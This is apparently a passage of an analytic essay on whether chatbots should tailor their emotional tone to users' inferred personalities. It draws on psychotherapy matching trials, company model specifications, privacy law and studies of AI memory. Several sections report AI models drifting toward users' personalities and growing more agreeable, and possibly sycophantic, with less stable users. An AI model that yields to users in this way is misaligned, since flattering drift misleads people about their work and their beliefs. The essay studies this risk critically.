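If asking people what they want is good policy, those who get what they ask for should do better. The broadest evidence comes from *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018), which combined 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients whose preferences were met had outcomes that were, on average, 0.28 standard deviations better than those of other clients (d = 0.28). This means the average client who got the preferred option did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

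Clients who didn't get their preference also had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. For example, if 20% of clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31% of the others would. But a 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of patients with depression, found no benefit for clinical outcomes such as symptoms. Patients were slightly more satisfied, though, and more likely to stick with treatment.

These findings apply only loosely to emotional style. Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* that most of the studies concerned choices between whole treatments, such as therapy or medication. Clients could also benefit from having a choice, or from seeing the therapist make an effort, even if the chosen treatment suited them no better than another.

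Before therapy began, Cooper and colleagues asked 470 clients at a low-cost British clinic what style they wanted from their therapist. The questionnaire covered how much the therapist should lead, how much emotion the sessions should stir up, whether to focus on the past or the present, and whether the client wanted warm support or focused challenge. The clients then saw trainees from one of five schools of therapy. Clients whose preferences fitted their therapist's school did no better than the rest, and their relationship with the therapist was no stronger.

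This counts against giving people the style they ask for, but the measure of fit was crude. Supervisors rated which preferences each school suited, and nobody observed what the trainees did in sessions. A trainee from a gentle school may well have challenged a client who wanted to be challenged, and such responsiveness would hide the benefit of a match. Stiles also co-authored this study. The clinic assigned clients mainly by which trainee was free, not at random.

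Clients who wanted challenge improved more than those who wanted warm support, whatever their therapist's approach. But the preference only predicted improvement and didn't show which approach would help a client more, so this is no reason for chatbots to challenge people more. Cooper and colleagues suggest the preference may be a sign of readiness to change.

Matching therapy to a client's preferences may work better when therapists keep checking what those preferences are. A 2025 study by Jacobsen, Falkenström and colleagues, summarized in Simply Psychology's *Session-by-session preference matching strengthens the therapeutic alliance*, linked a closer match between a session's activities and the client's preferences to a stronger working relationship. A chatbot comes closer to this by asking what someone wants in the current conversation than by relying on a style they picked in ChatGPT's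 settings months ago.

### When clients choose for themselves

*The impact of free choice in alcohol treatment* (Hell, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports the Self-Match trial, which compared letting clients choose their treatment with having an algorithm choose. The trial enrolled 402 people at a clinic in Odense, Denmark, which offered five treatments. Half watched an eight-minute video about the options and picked one. For the other half, an algorithm decided how structured the treatment should be, based on an interview about each client's problems, such as drinking, work, family and mental health.

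Six months later, heavy drinking days had fallen from about 17 a month to 3.4 among people who chose their treatment, and from about 15 to 3.6 among those assigned one by the algorithm. The groups didn't differ significantly in drinking or in how many stayed in treatment. About three-quarters of each group were satisfied with their treatment, but 80% of those who chose liked having a choice, while only 25% of those assigned a treatment liked having the decision made for them.

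Hell and colleagues had expected clients who chose for themselves to do better, but the trial did not show this. They argue that if clients do as well by choosing, clinics may as well let them. That is reasonable, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of three or four heavy drinking days a month. All the clients had also first had motivational interviewing, counseling that draws out people's own reasons to change, which could have masked a benefit of choosing.

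The trial also weakens the case for having a system choose on the user's behalf. Only about 29% of participants who chose their own treatment picked the one the algorithm would have given them, and they did no better than those who picked something else. The treatments may all have worked about equally well, in which case neither the participants' choices nor the algorithm's could have made much difference. The algorithm relied on people's problems rather than their personalities, so the trial didn't test trait tailoring.

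### Preferences combined with predictions

A trial of antidepressants in 2026 had a more positive result. Doctors in Brazil, Canada and the UK used a web-based tool, PETRUSHKA, to choose a drug for some of their patients and prescribed as usual for the rest. The tool used the patient's age, medical history and symptoms to predict how well each drug would work, then narrowed the list according to which side effects the patient most wanted to avoid (Psychiatric Times, *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics*, 2026).

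The trial included 520 adults with depression. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group, according to ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026). Symptoms didn't differ between the groups at eight weeks, but by 24 weeks the PETRUSHKA group had milder symptoms, averaging 7.1 on a depression scale from 0 to 27, compared with 9.2 for usual care. The difference in stopping rates appeared among patients in primary care but not among those who saw psychiatrists, perhaps because psychiatrists already know the drugs well.

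*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) warns that its trial wasn't double-blind and that a lot of data was missing. Patients who knew that a tool had picked a drug especially for them may have been more willing to keep taking it.

The trial also can't separate the effect of asking about preferences from the effect of the predictions, because every patient in the PETRUSHKA group got both parts of the tool. No group had its drugs chosen by biomarkers, so the trial didn't test the claim in the title of an accompanying editorial, "patient preferences beat biomarkers". Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive, in *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, that finding out which part of the tool works would take a much larger factorial study. Such a study could give some patients only the predictions, some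 only the questions about preferences, some both and some neither.

Just as patients are the best judges of which side effects they would hate, chatbot users are the best judges of which tone they find grating, though they may know much less about which tone will help them.

### Wants, needs and guesses

Critics object that people may ask for what feels good instead of what helps. If the user with the failed presentation tells the chatbot every evening, "Just say it'll be fine," and it complies each time, the user might never ask a colleague how the talk went. Complying with such requests can lead to sycophancy. In the Self-Match trial, participants who chose their own treatment picked supportive therapy, the option with the least evidence behind it, about twice as often as the algorithm assigned it. They did no worse for it, but they might have if the treatments had differed more. Wenger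 and colleagues found a similar gap in all four of their studies, where people mostly chose human replies but then felt more heard by the AI ones.

Stiles and colleagues anticipated the objection by distinguishing what clients need from what they want in the moment. They describe a therapist who sharply told a teenage client to get his dirty shoes off the couch. The boy hadn't asked to be spoken to that way, but his father had always indulged him, and the rebuke apparently helped a stalled therapy progress. This distinction defends responsiveness only by weakening its link to stated wishes. A chatbot that overrides a request based on its own judgment of what the user needs is assuming more than one that guesses the user is anxious.

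A more modest answer is to follow people's wishes about manner without changing the substance. A chatbot can be gentle on request and still mention that nobody has criticized the presentation. Many people would probably accept this. In interviews reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants valued a chatbot that listened before offering solutions, but they also found advice helpful when it challenged their views.

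The other main objection is that judging a user's mood in the moment is guesswork too. "I'm fine, whatever" could mean relief, exhaustion or anger. Rhoda's therapist could use silences and facial expressions to help tell which, but a chatbot has only text. A user who finds its tone insulting may also close the window without saying why.

Guesses about what a user wants in the moment are easier to correct than guesses about personality. If the chatbot comforts someone who wanted a plan, the user's next message will often show the mistake, and the chatbot can adjust after one bad reply. A wrong entry in a personality profile can shape hundreds of replies, and the user may never learn that it exists. But the two kinds of guess are harder to separate than supporters of responsiveness suggest, since knowing how a user normally writes makes a curt "fine" easier to interpret.

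## The case for a steady character and no personality profile

Supporters of the third view recommend keeping no personality profiles, which avoids wrong entries, and giving the chatbot one recognizable character for every user. Character here means the qualities that stay the same when tone varies. A good doctor sounds different when breaking bad news than when chatting about the weekend, but is honest and kind both times. Either reply to the user with the failed presentation could come from the same steady character. Supporters accept that the chatbot may choose between the two replies based on the user's words or mood, but they object to choosing based on a guess about what kind of person the user is.

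### Knowing what to expect

People learn how to interpret an adviser they know. "Great work" means more from a colleague who rarely praises anything than from one who praises everything. Tailoring makes a chatbot's praise harder to interpret. Suppose two people show it equally weak drafts. It tells the person it has rated as fragile that the draft is "a strong start", and tells the other that theirs "isn't ready". Even if both replies list the same faults, people judge how serious the faults are partly from the tone, so the first person may submit the draft. A user could learn over time how the chatbot talks to them, but they would have to relearn it whenever the system revised its estimate of their personality.

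A single character is also easier to test. The prototype based on the Zurich Model rates each of five traits as high, low or neutral, which allows 243 combinations. Testers would need 121,500 conversations to try 500 prompts on every combination, compared with 500 for a single character. Automated tests could manage that, but outside researchers would also have to invent a realistic user history to trigger each profile. And if someone complained that the chatbot had been cold to them, the company couldn't reproduce the problem without looking at that person's profile.

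OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument for publishing the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. With a public target, people can tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". They can also question how an AI is treating them, which is hard if the treatment depends on a rating they have never seen.

### Who pays for wrong guesses

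Trait tailoring raises a problem of fairness too, because its errors can fall on one group. In the earlier invented example of a real interaction, anxious people rated reassurance 7 and challenge 5, and calm people rated them 6 and 8. Splitting the benefit of tailoring by group gives a less cheerful picture than the average did:

| | Reassure everyone | Tailor, with 70% of guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
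| Anxious people | 7 | 6.4 |
| Calm people | 6 | 7.4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Anxious people do worse under tailoring because the chatbot challenges 30% of them by mistake (0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4). Calm people gain more than anxious people lose, so a company that looked only at the average score would call this a success. Even a perfect detector would only bring the anxious group back to 7, the score they get when the chatbot reassures everyone.

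### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Neither company's rules fully endorse a steady character, but under both, a model's tone may change while its values shouldn't. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the highest-level rules in a conversation. "User-level" defaults hold unless a user or developer explicitly asks for something else, whereas contextual cues or the user's history can be enough to override "guidelines".

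OpenAI treats warmth and professionalism as guidelines and wants tone to follow the moment. A user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back, and one who announces a place at law school should get an excited reply. But a user's history, including months of worried messages, can also shift a guideline, so OpenAI's approach leaves room for tailoring tone to inferred traits.

Being truthful, being objective and not sugar-coating things are user-level defaults, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". In one of the Spec's examples, a user complains of being bad at drawing faces, and OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as unhelpfully optimistic. Under these rules, a guess that someone is fragile could justify a gentler tone but not false comfort.

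OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. The detailed rules are strictest about politics. The model must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It must even decline to tailor political arguments to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to influence.

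The Spec covers privacy less fully where it affects tone. Its main privacy rule for models concerns requests for private information, such as a mayor's personal phone number. A separate guideline discourages unprompted personal comments, such as praising a user's sense of style when they asked about the weather. A chatbot could follow that guideline and still base its tone on a judgment about the user that it never mentioned. OpenAI also points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

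The company has revised the Spec twice since that version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither announcement mentions new rules on adapting tone.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare Claude to a good actor, who can take on different voices while keeping the same underlying values and personality. They want Claude to adapt its tone to the setting and to legitimate requests, but they rule out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. They also count privacy among the values Claude should weigh.

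Askell and colleagues also offer a test for manipulation. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Trait tailoring could pass this test if the company were willing to tell users something like "This reply is gentler because we estimate that you are high in neuroticism." Many users would dislike reading that, and a company that hid the estimate for this reason would fail the test.

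A model's character can change over time even when its developer publishes rules for it. OpenAI lists five updates between January and May 2026 that changed how ChatGPT's everyday replies sound. In January it made the default personality more conversational and better at adapting to context, and in February it made replies "more measured and grounded". Two updates in March adjusted the tone again, and one in May made conversation more natural. No personality profile was involved, but a user who had learned to read ChatGPT's manner in January would have had to relearn it several times by summer.

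### Models drift toward their users

A chatbot may adapt to users' personalities even if the company behind it writes no rule telling it to. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, tested this by having language models talk to each other. GPT-4o mini always played the user, with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", and one of 50 situations, such as asking for a refund. Another model played the helper, with no instructions about its own personality.

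Both models filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, exchanged ten messages each, and filled it in again with the conversation in view. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of seven helper models. They then calculated how closely the user's score on a trait tracked the change in the helper's score.

The helpers' personalities generally moved toward those of their users. The correlation was strongest for agreeableness, averaging 0.38 across the models, followed by conscientiousness (0.34), extraversion (0.31) and imagination, a version of openness (0.27). The helpers mirrored emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, least. Xing and colleagues conclude that users strongly influence agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, while emotional stability and imagination are more resistant. Larger models tended to shift more than smaller ones. The influence ran mostly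 from user to helper, since the helper's starting personality did not predict any change in the user's.

These effects are moderate. A correlation of 0.38 means the user's agreeableness accounts for about 14% of the variation in how much the helper's agreeableness changed (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

In a result that comes close to trait tailoring, the helper models became more agreeable when users were less emotionally stable, though nobody had told them to. The average correlation between the user's stability and the change in the helper's agreeableness was −0.30. A questionnaire can't show whether the helpers were being kinder or giving in, and that difference matters a great deal when the user has a mistaken belief.

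The study has limits. Its users were caricatures, and Xing and colleagues found that some overplayed their parts. When given four personalities to choose from, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the user's from the transcript 91% of the time, but it would probably do worse with real customers. The helpers were models from 2024 and early 2025. Because they answered the second questionnaire with the conversation in their context, a change in their answers may overstate any change in how they would write to the user.

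The drift supports the third view but also makes it harder to put into practice. It took only ten messages and no stored profile, so a company can't get a steady character just by deleting its records. It would have to train for steadiness and then check for it, for instance by giving a model the same weak draft after a cheerful conversation and after an anxious one. Instructions can also increase the drift, since the correlations grew stronger when the researchers told GPT-4o mini to mirror the user's personality.

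### What memory already holds

Supporters also object to profiles on privacy grounds. A company might record that someone is high in neuroticism in order to comfort them, but an advertiser could use the same record to sell to them by exploiting their worries. A new owner of the company could find another use for the record, or a thief could steal it, and people can't change their personality the way they can change a leaked password.

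ChatGPT's memory shows how such a record can build up without anyone intending to make one. The study that InternetUA described, presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 users and found psychological detail in 52% of them. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. Users had requested only about 80, or roughly one each out of an average of 26.

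A psychological detail isn't necessarily a trait. A note that someone gets nervous before exams is far from a neuroticism score, and these percentages don't show that ChatGPT used the notes to set its tone. People willing to share their archives with researchers may also differ from other users. OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected the entries, so the figures describe an earlier version.

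Deleting inferred traits would protect users less than it might seem. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which is facts extracted from what a user wrote, from inference, which is conclusions the user never stated. If a company deletes the conclusion "anxious" but keeps two hundred messages expressing worry, a model can reach the same conclusion again in seconds. A strict version of the third view would therefore limit what the model can see of past chats, and users would have to explain their circumstances again in each conversation. A looser version would keep facts and requests, such as a nut allergy or a wish for short answers, and tell the model not to draw conclusions about personality. That is more convenient, but users would have to trust that the model complied.

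### Which inferences users accept

Most participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were less alarmed by inference than this argument would suggest. The researchers built a tool that read 18 regular ChatGPT users' exported chats and showed them what a language model could infer about them. The inferences covered identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each person rated about twelve inferences. They picked half themselves, and the tool picked the other half as especially sensitive.

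Across 215 ratings, participants' average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, on seeing that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74.

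Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Inaccurate inferences caused discomfort too. The woman who was surprised by the inference about isolation also wanted to tell the tool "I only asked you one time" after it treated a single request as a lasting pattern of behavior.

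Comfort depended heavily on who would use the information:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company improves conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 |
| Outside apps personalize actions they take for the user | 2.34 |

These results offer some support for trait tailoring, which is meant to improve conversations. But Monteiro and colleagues asked about that purpose in general terms, not about a chatbot that becomes gentler with people it rates as anxious. The participants were also few and unusually familiar with AI. And users can't easily verify a promise to use inferences only for conversation, particularly now that, as the researchers note, OpenAI has introduced ads personalized to a conversation's context.

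Users who object to profiling may not be able to avoid it by writing more carefully. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 American adults four short comments each. From each comment, a language model could infer one personal attribute, such as age, occupation or birthplace. Participants guessed which attributes the model could infer. They identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random guessing. Only 8% got all four right.

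The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to reword the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One comment, about turning 30 and earning more respect for driving people around, revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model could still infer the job. In a sample the researchers examined closely, paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least successful, while making the text vaguer or more general usually worked.

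Personality would probably be harder to hide than the demographic facts Wang and colleagues tested. A writer can often conceal a demographic fact by removing a telltale detail, but clues to personality may be spread across many messages, in what someone worries about and how they phrase things, so hiding them could mean writing like somebody else. If users can neither foresee nor prevent an inference, their continued use of a chatbot is weak evidence that they consent to a profile.

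### What the law covers

European law regulates personality profiles but doesn't ban them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their behavior, health and preferences. A company whose chatbot estimates users' neuroticism from their chats is profiling them under this definition. It therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the users' interests, and must tell them what it does with their data. Users can ask the company to show them the profile, correct it or delete it. If the company relies on legitimate interest, they can also object to the profiling.

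Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Choosing a gentler reply about a presentation would rarely qualify. Health data gets stronger protection, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly. A record suggesting that a user is depressed could therefore need explicit consent, even if the company meant it only as a guide to tone.

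The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. High neuroticism isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, though a serious mental illness may count as a disability. Ordinary tailoring of warmth would not come close to breaking either ban, but a system that detected loneliness and used it to talk someone into ruinous spending might.

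The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover text chatbots. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission explained that the definition covers inferring emotion from how someone types, but not from the content of what they write. So an employer's chatbot could break the ban by inferring stress from a worker's voice, but not by inferring it from the content of the worker's messages. The definition also refers to emotions and intentions, so it may not cover inferring lasting personality traits, even from biometric data.

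California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't restrict inferring a user's personality or adapting tone to it.

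The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone's psychological trends or predispositions. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers have a right to learn of such inferences even when a company generated them internally. Both California and the EU give users ways to find out about a profile, but users have to suspect that it exists before they ask to see it.

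### A fixed style is also a choice

Critics reply that a chatbot with one character isn't neutral, because somebody chose its level of warmth and that level suits some people better than others. OpenAI concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". In the invented ratings, reassuring everyone protects anxious people from wrong guesses, but it leaves calm people with a 6 when they could have had an 8. Calm people get this worse result in every conversation, and the company isn't alerted because no individual error appears in its logs. Treating everyone alike can also favor whichever users the designers resemble or consult. Someone whose family shows affection by teasing might find a uniformly gentle chatbot cold.

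Supporters can answer that a steady character doesn't have to offer every user the same amount of reassurance. It can be blunt with a user who asks for bluntness and gentle with one who is crying. This answer removes much of the drawback, but it also brings the third view very close to responsiveness. The remaining difference is that the model keeps no profile of the user. The users who lose out are those who would do better with another style but don't know it, don't ask for it and don't show it in the conversation.

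## Large trials that matched treatments to client traits

Tailoring a language model's emotional style can help only if some users would do better with a style other than the model's default and their traits can be used to identify them. Psychotherapy researchers have tested a similar claim, the matching hypothesis, which is that outcomes improve when clinicians choose treatments according to clients' characteristics. The largest tests took place in clinics for alcohol problems, first in the United States and then in the UK.

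### Why matching looked promising

Clinicians in the 1980s could see that treatment helped many people with alcohol problems but that no single treatment worked for everyone. *Patient-Treatment Matching* (1997), a bulletin from the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), cites more than 30 studies that tried to identify which clients each treatment suited. In one of them, Ronald Kadden and colleagues compared training in coping skills with interactional therapy, which focuses on how clients relate to other people. The coping skills training did more to prevent relapse among clients with more psychiatric problems or more sociopathic traits, and the difference was still there 18 months after treatment ended. Clients with cognitive impairment did better in interactional therapy, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

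Some of the reported interactions gave clinics no reason to match clients to treatments. Richard Longabaugh and colleagues found that clients with strong social support did well in either of two treatments, while those with little support did better in cognitive-behavioral therapy, so a clinic that believed this result could have given everyone cognitive-behavioral therapy.

Matching also offered an explanation for why researchers usually found disappointingly small average differences between therapies. If each therapy suited some clients and failed others, the successes and failures would cancel out. In the invented example of reassuring and challenging chatbots, both styles averaged 6.5 even though each was two points better for half the users. Therapies with similar averages might likewise work very differently for different clients, in which case matching could bring large benefits.

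Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, warned that interactions between client traits and treatments in psychotherapy might be "infrequent, undependable, and difficult to detect". Researchers often measured many client characteristics, found that their therapies worked equally well overall, and then searched the data for a subgroup in which one therapy had worked better. A researcher who tests 20 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% significance level should expect to find one such result by chance.

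Smith and Sechrest also pointed out that if two therapies' equal averages hide a large interaction, it has to be a reversal, so each therapy must be the worse choice for many of the people receiving it. This is easy to accept for two styles of therapy but harder for some of the other variables researchers were studying, such as therapist experience. Experienced therapists got about the same results as novices, so a large interaction would mean that experience made therapists worse for some clients.

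Even a genuine match might not be worth using. In Kadden's study, accounting for the match raised the explained share of variation in outcomes from 10% to 16%. Smith and Sechrest thought this was probably too little to justify assessing every client and keeping two treatments available. They asked researchers to predict interactions before collecting data, define their treatments precisely and recruit enough people. Project MATCH, which the alcohol institute had started in 1989, did all three.

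### How Project MATCH worked

Project MATCH enrolled 1,726 people, more than any earlier trial of psychotherapy, and cost about $26 million, according to *Comments on Project MATCH* (1999), a summary by the investigators with responses from other researchers. It consisted of two parallel studies, one with 952 outpatients who had received no treatment immediately beforehand and the other with 774 aftercare clients who had just finished inpatient or intensive day treatment.

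The investigators randomly assigned each person to one of three therapies. All three lasted 12 weeks, and clients met their therapists one to one:

| Therapy | Sessions | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-behavioral | 12 | Teaches skills for handling the situations and moods that lead to drinking |
| Twelve-step | 12 | Encourages clients to join Alcoholics Anonymous, and confronts them about any drinking |
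| Motivational | 4 | Avoids argument and draws out clients' own reasons to change |

Therapists followed detailed manuals, and each delivered only one of the therapies. Supervisors monitored videotapes of the sessions. The investigators fixed their hypotheses in advance. *Project MATCH (Matching Alcoholism Treatment to Client Heterogeneity)* (1993) described the design years before the first results.

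The Project MATCH investigators tested 21 client attributes. The ten in which they had most confidence were severity of alcohol involvement, cognitive impairment, complexity of thinking, gender, search for meaning in life, motivation, psychiatric severity, social support for drinking, sociopathy and type of alcoholism. The other eleven included anger, alcohol dependence, religiosity, antisocial personality disorder and clients' confidence that they could stay sober. In *Project MATCH Hypotheses*, Longabaugh and Wirtz (2001) count 40 predictions, each with a theory of why a certain kind of client should do better in a certain therapy.

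Project MATCH assigned clients to therapies at random. This made it possible to test matching, because every therapy had both angry and calm clients, so the investigators could check whether the difference between therapies depended on anger. Frederick Glaser, one of the commentators, thought the trial was unpersuasive as a study of matching because it didn't match anyone to a treatment. A later Australian trial did use assessments to choose part of each client's therapy, but Coates, Gullo and colleagues found no overall effect on drinking (*A Randomized Trial of Personalized Cognitive-Behavior Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2018).

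To test for a match, the investigators calculated how drinking changed as a client attribute increased in each therapy. They counted a match when this relationship differed significantly between therapies in the predicted direction. For example, drinking might fall as anger rose in one therapy but not in another. The two main outcomes were the percentage of days clients didn't drink and how much they drank on the days they did. Researchers interviewed clients every three months until 15 months after they entered the trial. They interviewed the outpatients again at about three years, and reached 806 of the 952.

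Clients in all three therapies went from drinking on about 25 days a month before treatment to fewer than 6 afterward. The trial had no untreated group, so it couldn't show how much of this drop was due to therapy. Results were similar across the three therapies. The clearest difference was that 24% of outpatients in twelve-step therapy stayed abstinent throughout the year after treatment, compared with 14% and 15% in the other two.

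### The four matches

After the first year, only one of the ten leading attributes had produced a match that the investigators predicted. Over the whole trial, four of the 21 attributes did:

| Attribute | Clients | Pattern | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric severity | Outpatients | Those with few psychological problems did better in twelve-step than in cognitive-behavioral therapy (87% and 73% of days abstinent, six months after treatment) | Most of the first year, but not at three years |
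| Anger | Outpatients | Angry clients did better in motivational therapy, and calm clients did better in the other two | First year and three years |
| Support for drinking | Outpatients | Those whose social circle encouraged drinking did better in twelve-step than in motivational therapy (77% and 61% of days abstinent) | Three years only |
| Alcohol dependence | Aftercare | More dependent clients did better in twelve-step therapy, and less dependent clients in cognitive-behavioral therapy | First year, with no later follow-up |

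None of the four matches appeared in both outpatients and aftercare clients. The investigators accepted a 5% risk of a false match for each attribute, so if none of the 21 attributes had mattered, they would still have found about one match by chance each time they tested the full set.

The match between support for drinking and twelve-step treatment has a plausible explanation. Twelve-step clients went to more Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, which gave them sober company, and the match weakened when the researchers controlled for attendance. However, support for drinking is part of a client's social circumstances rather than their personality.

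Predicting who would do well was much easier than predicting who needed which therapy. *Matching Alcoholism Treatments to Client Heterogeneity* (Project MATCH Research Group, 1998) found that 11 of the 21 attributes predicted drinking at three years, whichever therapy people had received. Readiness to change and confidence in staying sober were among the strongest predictors. Only anger and support for drinking predicted which therapy would work better for a client at that point.

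### Anger and the gentle therapist

Anger is the client trait in Project MATCH most relevant to emotional style, because the prediction concerned how therapists treated easily provoked clients. Holly Waldron, William Miller and Scott Tonigan, who wrote the chapter on anger for Longabaugh and Wirtz, reasoned that angry clients tend to resist direction and confrontation. They expected these clients to resist motivational therapy less, because its therapists express empathy, offer choices and avoid arguing. Beutler's rule that people high in reactance need a less directive therapist rests on similar reasoning.

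Three years after treatment, the outpatients' average percentages of days without drinking were as follows:

| | Motivational therapy | Other two therapies |
|---|---|---|
| Angriest third | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| Calmest third | 62.4% | 73.2% |

This is a reversal like the one in the invented chatbot example, and its size is (76.4 − 66.3) − (62.4 − 73.2) = 20.9 percentage points. The matching effect also appeared in how much clients drank on drinking days. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so many hypotheses (p = 0.0005 for days abstinent).

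Yet the match explained only about 1.3% of the variation in days abstinent, because clients with the same level of anger and the same therapy still differed widely in how much they drank. Matching would also have had only a modest practical benefit. If a clinic that gave everyone one of the two directive therapies began sending the angriest third to motivational therapy instead, those clients' share of days abstinent would rise by about 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the clinic's clients, the gain would be 3.4 points, or about one more sober day a month. A clinic that started with motivational therapy for everyone and moved the calmest third out of it would gain about the same.

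The theory predicted only half of this pattern. Waldron and colleagues expected calm clients to do equally well in all three therapies, which would have made motivational therapy the best choice for everyone. Calm clients instead did worse in motivational therapy, and only this result made anger useful for choosing a therapy. The researchers suggest that calm clients may have been ready to act and wanted more structure, but this explanation came after they saw the result.

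The researchers tried to show that lower resistance caused the match, with mixed results. They had no direct measure of resistance, so they used five substitutes, such as whether clients recognized that they had a drinking problem and whether they agreed with their therapist about goals. Angrier outpatients agreed slightly less about goals, as expected, but were slightly more likely to recognize their problem. When the researchers adjusted for any one of the five measures, the match for days abstinent was no longer statistically significant, though in four cases it narrowly missed significance. The match for drinks per drinking day remained significant after four of the five adjustments.

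Researchers found no angry or confrontational responses in videotaped sessions from 22 motivational therapists, which gave some support to the idea that these therapists avoided provoking people. But the researchers hadn't yet examined the other therapies this way, so they couldn't say whether those therapists had been more confrontational.

There are two further problems with basing a rule about personality on this match. It didn't appear among aftercare clients, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also used the total score from a questionnaire that asked about both anger at the time and a lasting tendency to get angry, so the match could reflect a temporary state as well as a trait.

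### The British trial

In *UK Alcohol Treatment Trial*, the UKATT Research Team retested the matches from Project MATCH. The team randomly assigned 742 clients to motivational therapy or to a new therapy that helped them build a social network to support change. The clinics included National Health Service and social service facilities, and the team tried to recruit the kinds of clients those clinics usually saw.

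The researchers tested five hypotheses, based largely on the American results. They predicted that clients who were angry or less ready to change would do better in motivational therapy, and that those with weak social networks would do better in the network therapy. They also expected psychiatric severity and alcohol dependence to affect which therapy worked better, but didn't predict the direction. They followed up 93% of clients at three months and 83% at a year.

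None of the five hypotheses was supported. The researchers used several measures for some of the attributes and outcomes, so they ran more than 100 tests. Only two were significant at the 5% level, compared with at least five expected by chance alone, and both were in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The British trial's failure to repeat the anger result is especially informative because the trial used the same anger questionnaire as Project MATCH and a similar motivational therapy. Its shorter follow-up can't easily explain the failure, since Project MATCH had found the effect in the first year. However, the British trial compared motivational therapy with network therapy, which Project MATCH hadn't used and which may have provoked angry clients less than the American alternatives did. The result makes a general rule of "motivational therapy for angry people" hard to defend,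 but it doesn't rule out a match between clients' anger and how confrontational a therapy is.

### Why the trials found so little

One explanation is that the therapies worked mainly through what they had in common. Each gave clients a trained therapist who listened, a reason to stop drinking and an occasion to decide to stop. If those were what helped, it would matter little which therapy an angry or anxious person received. The UKATT Research Team took this possibility seriously because four quite different therapies had produced similar results across the two trials. Similar averages can't establish it, because they can also occur when one therapy works better for some clients and worse for others, but both trials looked for such reversals and found hardly any.

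Therapists may also have made up for poor matches by adapting to their clients, a possibility that Stiles and colleagues raised about such trials in general. However, the manuals and supervision limited how far therapists could adapt. Nick Heather, who commented on Project MATCH and later helped run the British trial, argued that the American results apply only to systematic matching, in which a formal rule assigns clients to treatments, and not to a therapist's skill in adjusting to each client. Trait tailoring resembles systematic matching when it sets a style by rule, as the Zurich prototype's table does.

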